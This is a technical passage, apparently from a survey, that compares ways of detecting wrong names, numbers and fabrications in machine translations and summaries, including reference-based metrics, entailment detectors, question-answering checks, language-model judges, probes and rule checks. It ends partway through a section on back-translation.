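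Binding is most reliable when the source is a table, because the row and column headings already connect each value to its subject and the program has to parse only the output. For ordinary text, an operator can limit binding to a few important facts, such as the dose and the size of each treatment group, and send unclear cases to a person. Extra columns could record negation, obligation and conditions, but the program could make mistakes in each one. Trained detectors, which compare the meaning of whole sentences, are another way to look for these errors.

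### Additions that are true

A preservation check can also flag an output that is entirely true. In an example from *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, a BBC article refers only to "Mr Juncker". The summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which was correct when the article appeared. A strict check flags both the title and the first name because neither occurs in the article.

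For this study, Cao, Dong and Cheung had annotators label 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by BART, an early summarising model. When the article didn't support an item, the annotators looked it up online:

| Label | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Not supported, but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Not supported, and false or impossible to confirm | 421 | 14.8% |
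| Taken from the article but used wrongly | 55 | 1.9% |

Just over half of the 862 additions were true. Maynez and colleagues, who also studied summaries of BBC articles, found that more than 90% of the additions in theirs were wrong. The difference may be partly because BART was a stronger model than the ones they tested, and because they judged longer phrases as well as single names. An operator can't assume that a name is wrong just because it isn't in the source.

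The team then tested a simple search that marked an item as unsupported if it didn't occur in the article. The search correctly classified 92.9% of the items as supported or unsupported. When the team treated every missing item as false, the search correctly classified only 81.3% as true or false. Both figures exclude 55 items that the summaries took from the article but used wrongly. One summary, for example, placed a power station in Swansea, which was the home town of a man in the article. The search would have accepted all 55, and including them would lower its accuracy on support to about 91%.

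Cao, Dong and Cheung also developed a method that compares how probable an item is with and without the article. It correctly classified 91.0% of the items as true or false, but in a further test it detected only 56% of the false additions. It is therefore not reliable enough to approve additions without a look-up.

Whether to count a true addition as an error depends on the task. In a translation, it should count unless the client has asked for explanations, because readers will assume the information comes from the original author. The same applies to summaries of medical and legal records. If a summary of the Eastvale record replaced "atorvastatin" with "Lipitor", a reader could conclude that the patients received that brand, which the record doesn't establish.

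In a news summary for general readers, adding "European Commission President" to Juncker's name gives useful background. Maynez and colleagues point out that a good summary reflects its intended audience. An operator could allow names and titles that the system finds in a trusted database, if they were correct on the date of the article. The date matters because a model could give someone a title they no longer hold. Juncker, for example, left office in 2019. A person should still review additions that a reader might act on, such as a dose or a deadline.

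### Mistakes in the source

A preservation check compares the output only with its source, so it passes an output that copies a mistake from the source. If a clerk typed a 40 mg dose as 400 mg, an output that repeats the 400 mg figure passes.

Mistakes in the source are common enough to matter. In one experiment by Asgari and colleagues, notes written by clinicians contained slightly more unsupported statements than notes written by GPT-4, though fewer omissions. If a model later summarises a clinician's note, the check compares the summary only with that note, not with the original conversation.

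Separate tests can find some of these mistakes. The two treatment groups at Eastvale should add up to the total enrolment, as they do here (840 + 410 = 1,250). If the clerk had typed 480 instead of 840, a program could report that the groups added up to only 890. It could also compare the 400 mg dose with the drug's usual maximum of 80 mg a day. The system should report the problem to whoever maintains the record and leave the figure unchanged in the output until that person corrects it, because a silent correction would hide the disagreement from the reader.

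## Comparison with metrics that use a human reference

Unlike a preservation check, the best-known automatic metrics for translations and summaries score an output by how closely it resembles a human reference. The score depends on wording and completeness as well as names and numbers, so one wrong name or number may have little effect on it.

### How the metrics calculate a score

*Overlap metrics* count the sequences of words or characters that the output shares with the reference. ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, reports shared words or short word sequences as precision, recall or F1. BLEU, a translation metric, calculates the share of the output's word sequences that occur in the reference, separately for lengths of one to four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. chrF calculates an F-score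 from shared character sequences, so a word with a different ending can still match in part.

BERTScore compares words by meaning rather than spelling. A language model turns each word of both texts into a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, and BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text. It can therefore give "people" most of the credit it would give an exact match for "patients".

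Developers train *learned metrics* on translations that people have rated. COMET turns the source, the output and the reference into lists of numbers, and a neural network calculates a score from them. MetricX is a language model fine-tuned to predict human ratings, and lower scores are better.

xCOMET, which Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *XCOMET*, introduced, also marks errors in the text as minor, major or critical. It turns these marks into a score between 0 and 1:

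error score = 1 − (minor + 5 × major + 10 × critical)/25, or 0 if this is negative

The model also scores the output against the source alone, the reference alone and both together. The final score is a weighted sum:

1/9 × source + 1/3 × reference + 1/3 × both + 2/9 × error score

If xCOMET marks one critical error, the error score falls to 0.6. That lowers the final score by only 0.09 unless the other three scores fall too.

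### What one wrong name or digit costs

Suppose a person summarised the Eastvale record as "Eastvale Hospital enrolled 1,250 patients, and Ana Ruiz gave 840 of them 40 mg of atorvastatin." The table compares output B and three variants with this reference, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The rewording is "Of the 1,250 people enrolled at Eastvale Hospital, 840 received atorvastatin (40 mg) from Ana Ruiz." Every text has 16 words, so precision, recall and F1 are equal within each comparison.

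| Text | Shared words | Shared word pairs | BLEU | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output B with both errors corrected | 15/16 = 0.94 | 13/15 = 0.87 | 0.82 | yes |
| Output B with only the number wrong | 14/16 = 0.88 | 11/15 = 0.73 | 0.61 | no |
| Output B | 13/16 = 0.81 | 10/15 = 0.67 | 0.57 | no |
| Rewording | 11/16 = 0.69 | 3/15 = 0.20 | 0 | yes |

The wrong number reduces the overlap with the reference by one word in sixteen. BLEU falls further because the number also breaks up longer matching sequences, but replacing "patients" with "people" in the corrected sentence would lower BLEU just as much. All three scores are higher for output B, which contains two fabrications, than for a faithful sentence that uses different words.

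One error has almost no effect on the score of a longer text. If a 1,000-word translation matches the reference except for one number, its BLEU score is about 0.9975. chrF also penalizes swapped digits only lightly, because 1,520 and 1,250 contain the same characters. In an exact copy of the 16-word reference, swapping the 2 and the 5 would lower chrF from 100 to about 95 with its usual settings, which count sequences of up to six characters.

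BERTScore handles the rewording better, but it may be even less sensitive to the wrong name. "Northgate" and "Eastvale" are both hospital names and appear in the same position in the sentence, so their embeddings are probably similar.

### Why the reference can mislead

A reference is only one of many correct versions. *BLEU Might Be Guilty but References Are Not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) found that typical references lack variety and tend to have the stiff wording common in translations. When linguists paraphrased the references, the metrics agreed better with human judgements.

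Sometimes a reference also settles a question that the source leaves open. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The proposal could be either man's. If the person who wrote the reference decided it was Mohan's, a translation that keeps the ambiguity could lose points even though it is more faithful to the source.

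Reference summaries cause further problems because their writers choose what to include. The Eastvale reference above leaves out the 18 withdrawals. An output that adds "18 withdrew" has lower precision against that reference, although the source supports the addition and a safety officer would want it.

A reference can also contain items that the source lacks, like the year "2016" in the summary of the London election article. This was common in the BBC collection XSum, where Nan and colleagues found that about one name in five in the references had no match in the article. A model that invents the same detail as the journalist therefore scores higher against the reference than one that keeps to the article.

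PARENT, a metric Dhingra and colleagues introduced in 2019 for text written from tables, reduces this problem by using the table as well as the reference. It credits a word sequence in the output if the sequence occurs in the reference or the table supports it. When it measures what the output omits, it gives little weight to parts of the reference that the table doesn't support. If the Eastvale record were a table, an output that included the 18 withdrawals would get credit for them, and one that omitted an invented detail from the reference would lose little. But PARENT still credits an invented detail that appears in both the output and the reference, so it can't replace a direct comparison with the source.

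### Errors in human translations

References can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues examined human references from WMT, an annual translation competition in which experts mark errors in both the references and the machine translations. Between 18.6% and 86.7% of the reference passages contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair, though some of this range reflects stricter marking for some pairs.

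In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs with ratings. In 2024, the best machine translation beat the reference in all three rated pairs, and the two English-German references ranked sixth and ninth out of 19. A metric that rewards similarity to the reference can therefore give a lower score to a translation that improves on the reference.

Three of the WMT datasets label errors in names separately. Name errors made up 2.6%, 7.4% and 14.7% of the errors in the references, and 87% of the affected passages had just one. A proofreader can easily overlook one wrong name, and a metric that treats the reference as correct will penalise an output that gets the name right.

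### Tests with planted errors

In *ACES*, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) tested metrics on 36,476 examples covering 146 language pairs. Each example has a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one, and a metric passes if it scores the good translation higher. The test for names and numbers has three levels of difficulty.

1. **Easy.** The two translations differ only in the planted error, such as "Garza" for "Madonna".
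2. **Harder.** The incorrect translation copies the reference except for "Garza", and the good one uses slightly different words.
3. **Hardest.** The incorrect translation still copies the reference except for "Garza", but the good one is worded very differently: "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though."

As the tests became harder, metrics that used a reference got worse much faster than metrics that used only the source. A similar problem arises when a translator converts units. If the reference contains "100 feet", the wrong translation "100 metres" has the same number, while the correct "30.5 metres" doesn't.

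The table converts some of the results to percentages of examples passed, where guessing would give 50%. The first column of results covers both nonsense words and errors in names, numbers, dates and units. The second covers examples in which only the source shows which translation is right. For instance, a German source sentence says that a manager fired a female baker, the English reference says only "the baker", and the metric has to rank "the female baker" above "the male baker".

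| Metric | Uses a reference? | Wrong items and nonsense words | Ambiguous reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | yes | 29% | not tested |
| chrF | yes | 43% | not tested |
| BERTScore | yes | 47% | 50% |
| COMET-20 | yes | 51% | 55% |
| COMET-22 | yes | 73% | 67% |
| MetricX (largest 2022 version) | yes | 86% | 50% |
| COMETKiwi | no | 75% | 84% |

BLEU did worse than guessing because many of the incorrect translations were near-copies of the reference. Of these metrics, MetricX was the best at detecting wrong items, but it did no better than chance when the reference was ambiguous.

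ACES also contains swaps like the one in output C. In one incorrect translation, a speaker visits Zurich in 1932 and Oslo in 1936 instead of the other way round. Learned metrics and BERTScore passed only about 53% of such examples on average when they used a reference, and metrics without one passed about 62%. A preservation check that compares items one at a time would also miss these errors, and adding a reference-based metric would do little to catch them.

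A second *ACES* paper (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2023) repeated the test a year later and found the same weaknesses. Some metrics had improved since 2022 and others had got worse. *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 47 metrics and found that those with a reference still often made poor use of the source.

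xCOMET does much better on single planted errors. Guerreiro and colleagues took English texts in which it had found no errors and swapped a name or number. The larger version, xCOMET-XXL, then marked an error in 93% of the texts with a swapped name, for both Chinese and Hebrew sources. For swapped numbers it did so in 97% of the texts with Chinese sources and all of those with Hebrew ones. The typical score fell by about 0.2.

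These detection rates don't measure false alarms, because the test used only texts in which xCOMET had already found no errors. In ordinary use, xCOMET marks many passages that people accept. *In the Blind* (2026) compares xCOMET's marks with those of human annotators in 542 translated documents. xCOMET found 45.8% of the errors that the annotators had marked, but only 19.8% of its own marks fell on one of those errors.

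The metrics' performance also varies with the kind of item. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) reports that COMET, xCOMET and MetricX-24 detected missing subjects and objects, but that no metric reliably detected a wrong title or rank. A preservation check could catch many of these errors if it used a glossary of official titles and their accepted translations.

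### Changing the reference instead of the output

A metric can take the source as input and still depend mainly on the reference. Gain and colleagues measured this on 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions by replacing either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence and leaving the translation unchanged.

| Metric | Original score | Wrong source | Wrong reference | Effect of wrong reference relative to wrong source |
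|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 10.4 times |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 1.5 times |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL (lower is better) | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 | 1.3 times |

COMET gave a score of 0.840 to translations unrelated to the source, because they still matched the reference. The newer metrics responded strongly to both a wrong source and a wrong reference. For MetricX, the wrong reference had the larger effect in translations into English, but the effects were almost equal in translations out of English.

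xCOMET's formula probably explains much of its result. A wrong source leaves the reference-only score unchanged, and that score has a weight of one third. A wrong reference leaves only the source-only score unchanged, with a weight of one ninth. If all the affected scores fell equally, a wrong reference would do 1.33 times as much damage, which is not far from the 1.5 that Gain and colleagues measured.

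For the REBEAL benchmark, Kim and colleagues made smaller changes than replacing a whole sentence. They took 705 passages in each of three language pairs, English to German, Chinese and Korean, and corrupted the references in seven ways. They then scored the same output against the clean and the corrupted reference. The table shows how often the corrupted reference gave the higher score, averaged over the three pairs. For a reliable metric, this rate should be close to zero.

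| Change to the reference | Example | xCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "I ahve a book" | 2% | 1% |
| Untranslated words | "He bought ein Auto" | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong language | Spanish instead of English | 12% | 14% |
| Replaced by a neighbouring passage | "He couldn't get up" for "He is tired" | 4% | 4% |
| Neighbouring passage added | "He is tired. He couldn't get up" | 3% | 0% |
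| Negation added or removed | "The drug did not improve symptoms" | 7% | 4% |
| Names swapped | "Pablo Picasso" for "Vicente Siso" | 27% | 23% |

The results for swapped names come from fewer passages (425 for German, 366 for Korean and 347 for Chinese) because the team left out those in which spaCy found no names. Among the one-third of these passages with the fewest names, the rates rose to 38% for xCOMET and 30% for MetricX.

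These figures measure how much a metric relies on the reference, not how well it detects a wrong name in an output, because the output is the same in both comparisons. If the output names the right painter, a reference that names the wrong one should lower the score or leave it unchanged, so a higher score is a sign that something has gone wrong.

The problem may lie partly in the test. chrF scores rose by an average of 43 points out of 100 with swapped names in the reference, although replacing names in a text should normally reduce its overlap with a correct output. An example in the paper's appendix suggests an explanation. The English source says that a device runs for about four hours on a full charge. The clean German reference and the one with a "swapped name" are different sentences that share only the words for "charged" and "4 hours". The English contains no name, and the surname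 "Weber" appears in the German where an ordinary word such as "voll" (fully) would fit. Kim and colleagues don't explain the different wording.

The swapped-name references may therefore come from texts that were already closer to the outputs than the clean references were. This would also explain why chrF rose most, by 49 points, in the passages with the fewest names, since fewer replacements would leave more of the similar wording. The same difference in wording could have raised the xCOMET and MetricX scores, so the 27% and 23%, and the rise to 38% and 30%, are weak evidence about names. A fairer test would change only the names in the clean reference.

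Kim and colleagues also studied naturally occurring errors. They took 288 English-German passages for which one of two human translations had no marked errors, and scored that translation using the other as the reference. The average xCOMET score was 0.961 when the reference also had no marked errors and 0.910 when it did. But COMETKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, fell slightly more, from 0.963 to 0.895. Passages with flawed references may be harder to translate or to score, so xCOMET's drop can't be attributed to the references alone.

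### When a reference still helps

A reference is most useful for deciding which omissions matter in a summary, since the source alone doesn't show what a reader needs. Suppose three people summarise the Eastvale record. All three mention Eastvale Hospital, 1,250 patients and atorvastatin, two mention the 18 withdrawals, and one calls the drug Lipitor. An operator could require every item that at least two people included and the source supports. The required list then has four items. Output B keeps only atorvastatin, so its source recall on that list is 0.25.

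Several references are a better guide than one to what a summary should keep, because one writer may leave out something important. The operator doesn't need new references for every document, because references for a sample can show which types of item people consistently keep, such as the number of patients and the number who withdrew. The check can then require those types in later summaries.

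For translations, the source already shows what the output should keep. In the ACES examples with missing phrases, chrF, which compares the output with a human reference, ranked the complete translation higher about 89% of the time. A version of the metric UniTE that uses the source instead of a reference did so 96% of the time.

A human reference can, however, reveal a failure that a preservation check would miss. If a translation model copies the source unchanged, the output contains every name, number and term, so source precision and source recall are both 1. In ACES, several metrics that use only the source also scored such copies higher than real translations, while most metrics that use a reference did not. A program that identifies the output's language would detect the copying without a reference.

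References also help to compare systems on a fixed set of test documents, where style and completeness matter as well as individual items. Good references are expensive. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, treat collecting them as a budgeting problem and find that mixing references of different quality can make metrics more reliable. An operator can run a preservation check on each reference and its source to catch a wrong name or number before it affects every system's scores.

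## Comparison with trained detectors and language-model judges

A preservation check passes output C, which swaps the two treatment groups. Catching this error requires comparing what the sentences mean. Trained detectors and language-model judges attempt this using only the source and the output, so they need no human reference either. They can catch many more kinds of error than a preservation check, including changed verbs and lost negations, but they sometimes miss a wrong digit that a simple rule would find.

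### Entailment models

A passage *entails* a sentence if the sentence follows from it. An entailment model takes a passage and a sentence and assigns a probability to each of three labels: the passage supports the sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. Given the Eastvale record and output C, a good model would put most of the probability on contradiction.

Many of these models can take only short passages, so the methods built on them differ mainly in how they divide a long source. SummaC, a method from 2022 that *Can We Trust the Judges?* describes, pairs every sentence of a summary with every sentence of its source. For each summary sentence, it keeps the highest support that any source sentence gives, then averages these values:

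score = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

Here Eᵢⱼ is the support that source sentence i gives to summary sentence j, and n is the number of summary sentences. The average can hide a serious error. If nine sentences score 0.95 and a tenth, with a wrong dose, scores 0.05, the summary still scores 0.86. Comparing single sentences also removes context. The summary sentence "Of Eastvale's 1,250 patients, 840 received atorvastatin" draws on two sentences of the record, and neither supports it alone.

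AlignScore, from 2023, compares each output sentence with longer chunks of the source and was trained on several tasks besides entailment. MiniCheck, a 770-million-parameter model trained on synthetic errors, matched GPT-4's accuracy at roughly 1/400 of the cost. Its scores agreed with human consistency ratings far better than the composite index *CHI* did.

How a method divides the source can matter as much as the model. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) ran a small entailment model on a laptop and tested it on 2,000 news summaries, about half of which contained fabrications written by ChatGPT. They measured the *AUC*, which is the chance that a detector gives a random faulty output a higher risk score than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. When the model received only the first 800 characters of each article, about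 a quarter of a typical one, the AUC was 0.567. When they split the whole article into chunks and scored each summary sentence against every chunk, it rose to 0.683. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average reduced the AUC to 0.633, although the lowest score should suit a summary with a single error. This is probably because one misjudged sentence is then enough to mark a good summary as faulty.

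### Detectors trained on planted errors

Errors are rare and expensive to label by hand, so many developers create them by altering correct text. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* trained its detector, FactCC, on correct sentences and altered copies. A program might add a negation or replace a name or number with another from the same article. Because the replacement also appears in the source, searching for it would not reveal the error, and the detector has to learn whether it fits the sentence. HERMAN, which Zhao, Cohen and Webber introduced in 2020, does this for quantities only. It checks the dates, numbers and sums of money in several candidate summaries and ranks higher those whose quantities the article supports.

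A detector of this kind may learn the habits of the program that planted the errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorted 620 wrong answers from two collections of model errors and found only one that involved a slip in a digit or unit, or a wrongly converted Japanese character. Most wrong numbers had as many digits as the right one, and many wrong names were of the same type as the right one, such as one former prime minister in place of another. These were answers to questions rather than translations or summaries, and researchers had induced some of the errors on purpose. Wang and colleagues did find lost digits in translations. Still, a developer should look at real errors before choosing which ones to plant.

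### Question-answering checks

If two texts contain the same information, they should give the same answers to the same questions. Raha, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Examination Framework*, turn this idea into a check with three steps:

1. A language model writes ten questions from the source and ten from the output. The right answer to each is "yes" according to the text it came from.
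2. The model answers the source's questions using only the output, and the output's questions using only the source. It may answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know".
3. A program calculates three scores. *Coverage* falls when the output can't answer a question from the source, *consistency* falls when the source can't answer a question from the output, and *conformity* falls when the output gives "no" to a question from the source.

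For output B, the question "Did Northgate Hospital enrol patients?" has no answer in the record, so consistency falls. For output C, the answer to "Did 840 patients receive atorvastatin?" is "no", so conformity falls. Coverage and consistency resemble source recall and source precision, but they apply to statements instead of items, so this check can detect a swap.

A question-based check can test only the details its questions cover. Ten questions could cover the ten items in the Eastvale record, but they would leave most of a company report untested. Raha and colleagues found that twenty questions made the scores only slightly more stable than ten did.

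### Language-model judges

A judge is a general language model that receives the source, the output and a question such as "Does the source support this sentence?" Most judges can also write a reason for their verdict. In 2026 several companies released *decision models*, which choose from a fixed list of answers and give each one a probability, but write no text.

Small error rates per sentence add up over a summary here too. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), a human annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B, an open model, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 29%. If a judge is wrong about 10% of sentences and its errors are independent, it makes at least one mistake in 41% of five-sentence summaries.

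Splitting the output can still help, because a judge that assesses a whole summary at once may overlook one wrong detail. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a system that their company sells. The system combines three models and divides each claim into parts. It caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries of full-length news articles, while one of its three models, judging each summary whole, caught 21.

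Judging without the source is a different task, because the model must rely on facts learned in training. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on passages and answers with altered facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified about 84% correctly, but most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. Errors were also hard to detect when the evidence was supplied. On records of AI agents' work that included the instructions and tool results, the best accuracy among the same models was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese.

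### Uncertainty scores and internal activity

Two further methods examine the model that wrote the output. An *uncertainty score* measures how sure that model was of its words. The simplest version uses the probability of each token. *Semantic entropy* instead has the model write several outputs, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how evenly they are spread:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of outputs in group k. If five of ten summaries give 1,250 patients and five give 1,520, the entropy is 0.69. If all ten give 1,520, it is zero, although all ten are wrong. The score therefore misses errors that the model makes consistently, and every extra output costs as much as the first.

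A *probe* is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognise fabricated names, dates and citations while a model was writing them. For each token, the probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is a list of numbers from one of the model's last layers, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability. An item's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because often only one part, such as the last digits of a year, is wrong. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also trained small additions to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy reached 0.71.

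These probes test whether a claim is true of the world, not whether it agrees with a source. Claude Sonnet 4 created the training labels by searching the web for each item, so a probe could accept "Lipitor" in the Eastvale summary because the drug exists. An operator would need probes trained on labels that compare the output with its source. Other researchers built such probes in 2024. In a test with known errors, the labelling process found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct items. The method requires access to a model's internals, but an operator could run the output through an open model, because a probe trained on one model can also detect errors in another model's text.

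### Results on shared test sets

LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark for this task, combines 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Its usual measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims a detector accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. In November 2026, the best systems scored about 79.5%.

Systems with similar scores can behave differently. Hobbs and Hinson compared their system with its three component models, which they don't name, on 2,992 claims.

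| System | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General language model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The general language model caught 12 percentage points more unsupported claims than model A, but its balanced accuracy was only one point higher because it also rejected more supported claims. On the full benchmark, the combined system caught 77.2% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 18.1% of supported ones. Even this system would produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use. If 2% of claims were unsupported, only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

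A detector's score also depends on the test set, as *Mycelium* argues. The decision model Jev scored 78.7% on the public leaderboard, but Do Rosario and Atef (2026) measured 73.3% on 495 claims from the benchmark's development set in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*.

Direct comparisons with item matching are rare. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges with a simple program that looked for exact and approximate matches in the source and checked arithmetic. The comparison used 2,700 outputs from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked fabrications.

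| Method | Type of output | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Source matching | Text written from a structured record | 0.667 |
| Source matching | Summaries | 0.575 |
| Source matching | Answers based on a passage | 0.569 |
| Source matching | All three | 0.640 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | All three | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | All three | 0.843 |

The researchers work for a company that sells a system with source matching as a central part, so this result is more credible because it goes against their interest. It is strong evidence against using item matching as a general test of faithfulness for free text, but it doesn't mean that item matching is useless. The program lacked the alias lists, unit conversions and other normalisation that a careful preservation check would use, and the test counted every kind of fabrication, including those without a new name or number.

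### Names, numbers and other errors

LLM-AggreFact labels claims only as supported or unsupported, so its scores don't show how well a detector handles names and numbers. The studies that report separate figures use different texts and methods:

| Study | Method | Names | Numbers | A harder type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raha and colleagues | Question-answering check | 86% | not reported | Wrong pronoun or other back-reference: 34% |
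| *LongNovel* | GPT-5.2 as judge | not reported | 83% | Events in the wrong order: 36% |
| *INVAR-Agri* | Small trained checker | not tested | 85% | Changed unit: 62% |
| *INVAR-Agri* | Rule check | not tested | 100% | Reworded obligations and negations: almost none |

Detectors find most wrong names and numbers. The result for names comes from 167 errors in news summaries. A language model decided whether each error matched one of the check's failed questions. The study doesn't report how often the questions raised false alarms.

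Simple rules can be very sensitive to invented numbers in real outputs, as well as to planted ones. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, an automatic number check found 98.9% of the overt fabrications that human annotators had confirmed in a sample of 50. Its false-alarm rate was 13.0%, and six of the seven false alarms were faithful amounts written in forms such as "$5 million". The check also missed 34 less obvious fabrications, mostly large amounts such as "3.3 billion".

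A rule-based check needs the right record to compare the output with. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) studied false statements by AI agents about the results of their software tools. Pattern matching detected 45% of the wrong counts, while a system that looked up each claim in a stored record of the tool's result detected 87.6%.

Language models can also make mistakes because of a number's form. *NumPert* (2025) altered the numbers in claims that models had to check against evidence. All the models tested were highly vulnerable to these changes, especially when the alteration hid digits or made a number negative.

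Numerical errors were also the most common kind confirmed in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), which audited an automatic verifier of medical answers. Experts confirmed 59 distinct fabrications, 25 of which involved a numerical threshold. But only 284 of the verifier's 606 flags were real fabrications. Another 235 were the verifier's own mistakes, and the rest came from differences between guidelines or between versions of the same guideline. A preservation check could help catch the threshold errors, but it would need to be given the guideline and version that the answer was supposed to follow.

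### Long sources

*LongNovel* tested detectors on 600 summaries of Chinese and English novels, half of which contained fabrications. The passages ranged from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. The table gives balanced accuracy for the shortest and longest passages.

| Detector | 16,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 67.0% |
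| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on this task | 77.3% | 76.0% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 50.0% | 31.0% |

Most models did worse on longer sources, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not. Training brought the small Qwen model's scores close to those of much larger models, although its training data contained the same kinds of planted error as the test. MiniCheck did no better than guessing, even on the shortest passages. Its scores below 50% may partly reflect invalid answers, which the researchers counted as wrong.

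A preservation check can search a whole novel for a name without overlooking any of the text, but a fabricated number is more likely to match something by chance in a long source.

### Rules and a trained checker on the same translations

*INVAR-Agri*, by Timo Oksanen, gives the most direct comparison between a preservation check and a trained detector. Oksanen planted 5,332 errors, one per passage, in two farm machinery manuals whose translations together cover 24 languages. He used fixed rules to plant 1,094 number errors and 383 unit errors, and a language model to plant 1,098 opposites (such as "switch on" for "switch off"), 756 weakened obligations, 988 removed negations and 1,013 dropped conditions.

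The rule check compares the numbers and units in the English text with those in the translation. The trained checker is EuroLLM-1.7B, a small open model for European languages. It takes both texts as input and outputs either "Same meaning" or "Check" followed by the difference it found. Oksanen trained it on 17,295 examples from ten other manuals, about half with planted errors. Training took one to three hours on a single desktop machine. He repeated the training three times, and the table gives the averages.

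| | Rule check | Checker before training | Trained checker | Rules and trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number errors found | 100% | 26% | 85% | 100% |
| Unit errors found | 100% | 15% | 62% | 100% |
| All errors found, except dropped conditions | 35% | 22% | 90% | 97% |
| Unmodified passages flagged | 0.8% | 18.5% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| Harmless edits flagged | 37.7% | 32.2% | 12.7% | 38.7% |

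The trained checker found 93% of the opposites, 96% of the weakened obligations, 98% of the removed negations and 97% of the dropped conditions, while the rules found almost none of these. The paper's text gives the share of unmodified passages flagged by the rules as 0.8%, but its table gives 8.0%. Only the lower figure can be right, because the combination flags every passage that either method flags, and it flagged only 4.0% of the unmodified ones.

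Of the 432 harmless edits, 111 changed a thousands separator and 47 changed the spelling of a unit. The rules flagged all 158 of these, which account for all but about five of their false alarms. If the rules could recognize these two kinds of change as harmless, their false-alarm rate would fall from 38% to about 1%.

The checker's weakness with numbers is harder to repair. Oksanen created the training errors by doubling numbers, halving them or multiplying them by 1.5. For the test, he changed one digit or moved the value up or down by a factor of ten. The trained checker found 93% to 99% of the changed digits, depending on the training run, but only 4% to 55% of the numbers that were ten times too small. It missed every change from newton metres (Nm), a unit of torque, to newtons (N), a unit of force, and found 10% to 30% of the changes from kilowatts to watts. It had learned to detect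 particular changes rather than to compare quantities. A rule that compares the value in the source with the value in the output avoids this problem because it needs no examples of errors.

### Alerts on real translations

To see how many alerts would be correct on real text, Oksanen ran one version of the trained checker on all 500 unmodified passages of a Finnish manual. It flagged 20 passages. He read each one and found only one real difference, a missing "whenever possible".

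The other 19 alerts came from two features of Finnish. In ten, the checker treated "tulee", a normal way to state an obligation, as the weaker "should". In nine, it reported a missing negation because the translator had expressed a prohibition in another way. Training probably contributed, because Oksanen had left out the 18.3% of the original translation pairs that differed from the English in features such as obligation or negation, which left few examples of harmless differences.

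Professional translations probably contain few errors, so few alerts can be correct. But the checker may also have missed some errors. Oksanen read 20 of the 480 passages it didn't flag, and two differed from the English. One had an added word, and in the other, the corpus had paired the wrong texts. He didn't review the rule check's alerts in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show which method is more precise on real translations.

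### A back-translator that hid errors

An editor who reads only English could have a model translate a foreign manual back into English and compare the result with the original. Oksanen also tested this method, training the same EuroLLM model on 198,030 pairs from the training manuals. He then used an automatic rule to determine whether each planted error was still visible in the back-translation.

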